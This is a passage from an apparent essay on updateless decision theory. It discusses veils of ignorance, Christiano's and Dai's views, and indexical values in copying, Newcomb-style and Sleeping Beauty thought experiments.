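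Ngo doesn't think an agent should accept every offer like this. He says it would be crazy to give one's resources to an agent that wants to maximise pain just because pain is easier to create than pleasure. The commenter replied that an agent that maximises expected value has to accept whenever its prior makes the exchange look good enough. The ignorant agent can rule out the exchange only if it gives pain-maximisers very little weight or already has values that count against pain.

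### Fairness and rationality

Ngo remarks that making the agent ignorant of its values brings UDT closer to an ethical theory. The idea resembles the veil of ignorance, which John Harsanyi and John Rawls used in different ways. Under Harsanyi's veil, as *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* describes it, you have an equal chance of being each individual and then face that individual's prospects. Rawls gave people behind his veil no such probabilities, and thought they would choose principles that protect the worst off.

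Both veils are moral devices. Someone who wants to be fair imagines not knowing their own position to find out what fairness requires. A selfish person can admit that they would have chosen differently behind the veil and ignore this without making a mistake in reasoning. The updateless argument, by contrast, implies that A chooses irrationally if it keeps all 100 units, even if A doesn't care about fairness. Harsanyi's veil also gives equal weight to everyone in a population, whereas the universal utility function weights agents by their prior probability and includes agents that never exist.

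In *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, a transcript of his interview with Robert Wiblin, Christiano separates two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is how far to act as if your decision determined what others had expected of you. For example, revealing a friend's secret might do some good, but your friend would not have told you if you were known for revealing secrets. The second is how much to sympathise with values you don't share because you could have been in the position of someone who holds them. Christiano leans towards being nice to other value systems, though he describes this as the weirder subject.

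A reputation for keeping secrets benefits the person who has it, but A gets nothing from serving B's values once A exists. The designer's point of view doesn't give A a reason to serve them either. Christiano expects even causal decision theorists to agree, if pressed, that nobody should build a machine that follows their theory, because the results would be bad. But builders who know they hold A's values would want a machine that keeps all 100 units, unless they also care about B's values or expect something in return.

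### Caring about oneself

An indexical value refers to "me", "here" or "now". Wanting to be free of pain oneself is indexical, while wanting a particular person to be free of pain is not. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists as an open problem that indexical values "are not reflectively consistent", meaning that an agent with such values would want to change them after thinking them through.

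Suppose someone will copy a selfish agent tonight. Both copies will wake up with its memories and $100, one in room 1 and the other in room 2. The copy in room 1 can give up $10 to get the other copy $30. Tonight, the agent regards itself as equally likely to wake up in either room, so it values a policy of giving at 0.5 × $90 + 0.5 × $130 = $110, compared with $100 for keeping the money. In the morning, the copy in room 1 sees the number on its door and keeps the $10, because it no longer cares about the copy in room 2. The agent would therefore want to remove this selfishness before the copying.

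UDT has no such conflict, because its utility function applies to a whole course of events. A description of those events can include what the person in each room receives, but it doesn't mark one of them as "me". An updateless agent can favour the person in room 1, but then the copy in room 2 favours that person too. Dai puts "solves" in quotation marks when he says that UDT solves the problem this way, since people do seem to have indexical values.

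One reply under Dai's post compares these values to hyperbolic discounting, in which a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, and so changes their mind when the thirtieth day comes. In both cases, versions of the same agent disagree about what matters. The commenter accepts that this may describe people accurately, but thinks rational agents would settle the disagreement by negotiating among themselves, and that committing in advance to caring about one's copies is always sensible.

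This works well for an agent that thinks about it the night before. But if the agent made no commitment, the copy in room 1 has no selfish reason to act as though it had. Similarly, an agent that first hears of Omega's game after the coin has landed gains nothing by paying. A and B never shared an earlier self that could have committed them to anything.

Indexical values also weaken the argument that an agent should cooperate with a predictor because it might be the predictor's simulation. Suppose the agent sees $1,000,000 in the large transparent box and thinks it may be a simulation that will end once it chooses. If it cares how much money the real agent gets, it has a reason to leave the $1,000. But an agent that cares only about itself gains $1,000 by taking both boxes if it is real and loses nothing if it is a simulation, so it takes both, however likely it is to be a simulation.

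Caring only about the real world can be indexical too, if "real" means "the world I am in". An agent that cares about both the heads world and the tails world before the toss, but only about the tails world after seeing tails, has changed its values much as the copy in room 1 did. The agent could reply that it only ever cared about the real world and has now found out which one that is. In that case, its beliefs changed but its values didn't. Both descriptions fit an agent that refuses to pay Omega.

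Dai raises a related doubt about cases like Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. UDT treats rival ways of reasoning about one's own existence as different preferences, and he asks whether that is right and where the preferences would come from. The price Beauty should pay for her coupon depends on how she values a world that contains only Snow White, and telling her to be selfish doesn't determine that value.
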